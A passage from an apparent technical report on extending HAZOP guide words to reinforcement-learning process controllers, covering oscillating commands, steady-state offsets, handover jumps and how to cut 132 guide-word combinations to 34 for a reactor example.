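MORE was nearly useless when applied to the order of messages but productive with the other parameter. If the analyst had judged the guide words by message order alone, MORE and PART OF would have seemed ready for removal. These counts come from one analyst on one project and are weak evidence about valves, but they suggest that a team should try new parameters before new guide words.

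For a learned controller, six properties of the output seem worth pairing with the standard words.

| Property | What the team can measure | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The command against the intended output | LESS: the valve is 20 points too far closed at 92 °C |
| Rate of change | The largest change between two cycles | MORE: the valve command falls by 15 points in one cycle |
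| Oscillation | The total distance the command travels in a day | MORE: the valve swings every minute while the plant is steady |
| Coordination between outputs | The two commands plotted against each other | REVERSE: the valve closes as the feed rises |
| Stated confidence | How often the true value falls within the stated margin | MORE: the margin is too narrow (only in designs that state one) |
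| Handover between automatic and manual | The jump at the switch, and who controls each output afterwards | PART OF: the operator takes the valve but the network keeps the feed |

Value has had most of the attention so far. The other five catch faults that can pass every check on value.

### Commands that swing

Suppose the reactor is at 80 °C and the network switches the valve between 40% and 50% every minute. Both commands are within the safe bounds and their average is right. The temperature moves up and down by about 0.2 °C, too little for anyone to notice. But in a day the valve travels 14,400 percentage points, equal to 144 full openings or closings, and it will wear out early. A HAZOP team could record every other command as MORE and the rest as LESS, but applying MORE to the parameter "oscillation" describes the fault in one line.

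Learned controllers do this often enough that researchers have studied the fault. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes it as an obstacle to using them in many real settings, partly because it wears out equipment. The extreme form is "bang-bang" control, in which the command jumps between its two limits. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant with three commands. The controller has to bring the plant's main output from 50 to a target of 70 with little energy use and wear. They trained 50 controllers with each of three methods and ran each controller for 200 steps. In the run they show for DDPG, one of the methods, the controller switched its commands from one extreme to the other and never settled. Soft actor-critic oscillated before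 it reached the target.

Gu and colleagues blame the DDPG result on the critic, a second network that scores possible commands during training and often overrates extreme ones. They also warn that a reward based only on squared error encourages bang-bang control, because it has no penalty for effort. Their own reward included small penalties for energy and wear, but none for changes in the command itself.

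An output that swings between extremes can also earn a high reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), a learned controller drove two motors to reduce the vibration of a pair of cylinders in a current. By the end of training, both motor commands alternated between −1 and +1 with almost no values in between. Even the settings that the researchers considered poor reduced the vibration by about 85%. A motor may tolerate this for a long time, but a control valve would not, so the team needs a travel limit from the valve's manufacturer.

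Designers can train for smoothness, and the gains can be large. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, used regularisation, an addition to training that steers the network towards smoother mappings from readings to commands. In tests on a real four-rotor drone, it cut power consumption by almost 80%. Smoother control usually involves a trade-off. *NFQ2.0* (2025) reports tests on a cart that balances a pole, in which every non-zero command incurred a thousandth of the standard penalty for a step. The controller moved visibly less, but its largest deviation from the target grew slightly. That controller came from training episode 341. A version from five episodes earlier balanced the pole slightly better but took five steps longer on average to stabilise it, which is another reason for a worksheet to name the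 exact version of the weights.

*Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* points out that a smooth mapping from readings to commands can't guarantee a smooth sequence of commands. The reactor's network could pass the slope test for REVERSE, with a gentle, correct slope everywhere, and its commands could still swing because of noise on the thermometer or delay in the loop. The team therefore has to measure travel while the controller is running.

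It shouldn't assume the worst, either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared four learned controllers with a classical one calculated from an exact model of the plant. One measure is the total movement of the command during a test. The columns give the training methods, and lower figures mean a smoother command.

| Simulated plant | Classical | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
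|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred chemical reactor | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 3.50 |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 45.86 | 21.34 | 10.91 | 22.37 | 19.15 |
| The same masses, with noise and disturbances | 106.2 | 109.1 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 86.5 |

On the reactor, two learned controllers were smoother than the classical one and two were rougher. On the masses, all four were smoother until the researchers added noise. DDPG's total then rose fivefold, to slightly above the classical figure. A supplier's smooth curves from a noise-free simulation are therefore weak evidence against MORE oscillation.

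The same study contains a warning about plants that change. Gain margin measures how much more strongly a loop could respond before it began to swing without dying out. On the reactor, the classical controller had a gain margin of 40 and the learned ones had between 1.83 and 2.51. If these figures are in decibels, as the paper's definition implies, the learned controllers could tolerate a response only 23% to 34% stronger than the one they trained on, while the classical controller could tolerate one 100 times stronger. (As with phase margins, such a figure applies to a network only near one operating point.)

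### Commands that stay at a limit

A command that stays at 0% or 100% for hours is sometimes a fault. In Gu and colleagues' tests of DDPG and its later refinement, TD3, each training run either solved the task or got stuck on a bad solution. One failed TD3 controller drove the plant's output to 100 when the target was 70, and because it always gave the same command in the same state, it never tried anything else. All 50 runs used the same method and settings and differed only by chance.

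But the best TD3 controllers also held two of their three commands at the limits of the range, one at −1 and one at +1, and were right to do so because these settings minimised energy and wear. An alarm that sounded whenever a command reached a limit would have gone off throughout the best runs. The team should instead look for a command that stays at a limit while the control error persists. For example, having the cooling valve 100% open is appropriate at 95 °C but needs explaining at 70 °C.

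Gu and colleagues then fixed those two commands at the values TD3 had found and used an ordinary PID controller for the third. This hybrid had a total reward of −203.46 (closer to zero is better), compared with −204.92 for the best TD3 controller and −291.56 for a PID controller with neutral values for the other two commands. The hybrid kept the values TD3 had found and removed the risk of a bad training run from daily operation. Gu and colleagues all work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing and funded the project. The fixed values are the best ones for the conditions they tested, so a HAZOP team would apply OTHER THAN to these values and ask what happens at another target.

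### An error that never goes away

In steady conditions, the integral term of a PID controller keeps moving the valve until the error is zero. A network that calculates each command from current readings alone has no such term. If the valve has to stay at 50%, the temperature has to stay at whatever value makes the network output 50%, which is why the reactor with the fouled jacket settles at 84 °C.

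The worksheet can mislead at that point because the 50% command holds the reactor steady, and someone who looks only at the flat temperature trend may see nothing wrong. The team can see the persistent offset by comparing the temperature with its target, so it is useful to consider control error alongside the command's value.

Besides fouling, the limits of training can cause lasting offsets. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022) explain in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* that the network only approximates the best controller and that training stops after a finite time. They added a feature that imitates an integral term, which reduced the steady-state error by up to 52% compared with a standard DDPG controller, so nearly half of the error remained even in the best case.

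The reward can also contribute. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites an earlier finding that rewards based on the squared error can leave notable offsets, while rewards based on the absolute error leave smaller ones. This is plausible because an error of 0.1 °C gives a penalty of 0.1 under an absolute reward but only 0.01 under a squared one, so removing the last tenth of a degree improves the squared reward very little. The paper adds an integral term to the squared reward and reports a smaller offset without large spikes.

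Agyei and colleagues found no such problem. All four of their learned controllers reached zero steady-state error on the simulated reactor, to the two decimal places reported. Much of the difference is probably due to their reward, which was the same cost function that defines the classical controller and penalises accumulated error as well as present error. They also ran that test on the plant model used in training, so it is weak evidence of how the controllers would perform on a plant that has changed since.

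Experience on real equipment supports the same remedy. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and its control system has to keep the plasma from drifting up or down. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) added an integral term outside the network to deal with differences between simulation and machine. In simulation, the combination worked on four reconstructed plants with no change to the network. On the machine, the network followed its target about as accurately as the existing PID controller, to within millimetres, and used less control effort. Smoothing may also help. In *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), smoothing reduced the steady-state error and the time the level took to settle in a simulation of two connected water tanks.

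A HAZOP team that finds a PI or PID controller on the drawing should ask which error it integrates. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, the network continually adjusts the constants of a PID controller, which calculates the command. Its integral term acts on the real control error, so it can remove an offset in the temperature. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a PI controller instead acts on the gap between the valve position and the position that a learned function recommends. That design gave smoother control than the alternative in the same study, with no explicit penalty on roughness. But if the learned function recommends 50% when the product needs 56%, the PI controller will bring the valve accurately to 50% and keep it there.

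### Coordination, confidence and handover

Coordination can fail even when each output behaves acceptably by itself. Suppose the feed and the cooling valve both swing by a tenth of their normal values over a 20-minute cycle. If they rise and fall together, heat and cooling stay in balance and the temperature holds steady. If one rises while the other falls, the reactor warms at 0.4 °C a minute for ten minutes and cools at the same rate for the next ten, so its temperature swings by 4 °C. Each command has the same value, rate of change and travel in both cases, so the cases can be distinguished only by comparing the outputs.

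Before using stated confidence as a parameter, the team has to check that the design states one. Soft actor-critic trains a network to produce a range of possible commands and then picks one at random. Gu and colleagues explain that the method rewards randomness along with good control, so the width of the range partly reflects how much randomness the designers asked for. A wide range may look like low confidence, but the width shouldn't go into the worksheet as confidence unless somebody has checked it against real errors.

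When an operator switches a PID loop from manual to automatic, most control systems first set its integral term so that the first automatic command equals the operator's last one. A network may lack an equivalent feature. Suppose the reactor's jacket has lost a quarter of its heat transfer and an operator is holding 80 °C by hand with the valve 60% open. When the operator switches to automatic, the network receives the same 80 °C reading as on any normal day and outputs 45%. The valve closes by 15 percentage points, and the reactor begins to warm at 0.5 °C a minute.

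Adding the missing 15 points to the network's command and letting the addition fade over an hour would remove the jump. But as the addition fades, the reactor warms until the network sends 60% without it, which in mild weather happens at 89 °C, one degree below the alarm. The team would find the jump by applying MORE to rate of change, and the temperature at which the reactor settles by applying MORE to control error. It needs both, because an engineer who fixed only the jump might reasonably believe that the handover was now safe.

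The tokamak tests seem to have included a handover in each of seven plasma discharges. The researchers compared the PID controller's performance from 450 to 550 milliseconds with the network's from 550 to 650. Averages over such periods are a fair test of accuracy, but they can hide a brief jump at the handover, so a plant team should ask for the trace around it.

### From 132 combinations to 34

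The six properties have a cost. With eleven guide words and two outputs, the number of combinations is

$$11 \times 6 \times 2 = 132$$

which is as many as in the SCSC's table for data, and again 11 hours' work at five minutes each. Using the five cause words as guide words would add another 60 combinations, or five hours. And this is for one operating condition. Separate passes for start-up, normal running, restart and shutdown would quadruple the total.

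*A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems* (Beckers, Holling and colleagues, 2016) describes a good way to shorten such a list. The analyst marks each combination as one to consider, as impossible, or as covered by another. Each dropped combination needs a written reason or a reference to the entry that covers it. Writing this down takes seconds and lets a later reader check the decision.

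For the reactor, the team first uses the design to reduce the number of combinations. The network does not output a confidence value, which removes 22 combinations. Coordination belongs to the pair of outputs, so the team examines it once, which removes 11. One switch hands over both outputs, so the team also examines handover once, which removes another 11 and leaves 88. The team then goes through the guide words for each property.

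| Property | Guide words kept | Times examined | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | NO, MORE, LESS, REVERSE, OTHER THAN, EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER | 2 | 18 |
| Rate of change | MORE, LESS | 2 | 4 |
| Oscillation | MORE | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination | MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE | 1 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | None in this design | 0 | 0 |
| Handover | NO, MORE, PART OF, EARLY, LATE | 1 | 5 |
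| **Total** | | | **34** |

Some combinations of guide word and parameter can be dropped. NO rate of change means a frozen command, which NO value already covers. LESS oscillation is not a deviation, because the intention is to have none. AS WELL AS value means an extra move on the other output, so it belongs under coordination. Reviewing the 34 remaining combinations at five minutes each takes just under three hours. Another team might keep 30 or 40, but the exact number matters less than writing down the reasons.

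Beckers and colleagues cut the list further in their own trial, to four guide words: NO, UNINTENDED, EARLY and LATE. Eight master's students who also worked in the car industry used them to analyse an electronic steering lock. The researchers left out the other guide words to save time, though MORE and LESS are probably of little use for a lock that is either open or closed. The students' entries had high precision, meaning that most of what they wrote was right, and group discussion improved it significantly. But precision doesn't measure what they missed, so the result can't show whether the shorter list was enough.

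The robot projects show roughly how much waste a full list creates. The figures below exclude one extra analysis done only for the walking aid.

| Robot | Deviations considered | With a meaningful interpretation | Leading to a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with an arm | 1,694 | 768 | 394 |
| Walking aid for patients | 993 | 297 | 157 |
| Later factory co-worker robot | 2,520 | 152 | 86 |

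In the last project, only 3% of the combinations led to a recommendation. Yet each study took one analyst less than half a month, so most of the useless combinations can't have taken more than a minute or two each. One person can remove many of them before the meeting, which takes less staff time than having six people do it around a table.

The walking aid also shows the danger of cutting too much from the list. One hazard, a patient falling because the robot upset his or her balance, turned up in 88 places in the main analysis, so almost any shortened list would have revealed it. Another, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, turned up only once. Robotics experts had missed it in the preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler study they did together in a workshop. If the analyst had dropped the one combination that revealed it, the hazard would probably have gone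 unrecorded. Guiochet kept even the guide words that yielded nothing on one robot, because they might apply to the next.

### Has anyone compared the lists?

No published trial appears to compare the standard guide words with an extended list on a learned controller. The robot studies in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* used standard words nearly throughout and compared the results with those of a different method. For the walking aid, the guide-word analysis identified every hazard from the preliminary analysis and several new ones, which supports the method but doesn't show whether an extended list would do better. Jurkiewicz and colleagues compared using guide words with using no method. Qi and colleagues and Chambers each applied their own guide words to one example.

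Researchers could test whether the ten new words help by planting known faults in a simulated controller, such as a region where the valve moves the wrong way and a jump at handover. Some teams would get the standard words with the six properties, and others would also get the new words. The researchers would then record how many of the planted faults each team found and how long it took.

An experiment comparing two lists of guide words would need many people. Jurkiewicz and colleagues compared having guide words with having none, and with 64 professionals they had only about a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found. The difference between two lists is probably smaller. A HAZOP also needs a whole team for each result, so 64 engineers in teams of four would supply only 16 results.

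Companies could collect weaker evidence with almost no extra work. HAZOP worksheets already have a column for the guide word, and a team that tries the new words could mark which findings it would have missed without them. Members would sometimes misjudge this, since a deviation seems obvious once somebody has mentioned it. But if GENERALISATION FAILURE repeatedly led to findings that nobody had reached through LESS or OTHER THAN, that would be a good reason to keep it.
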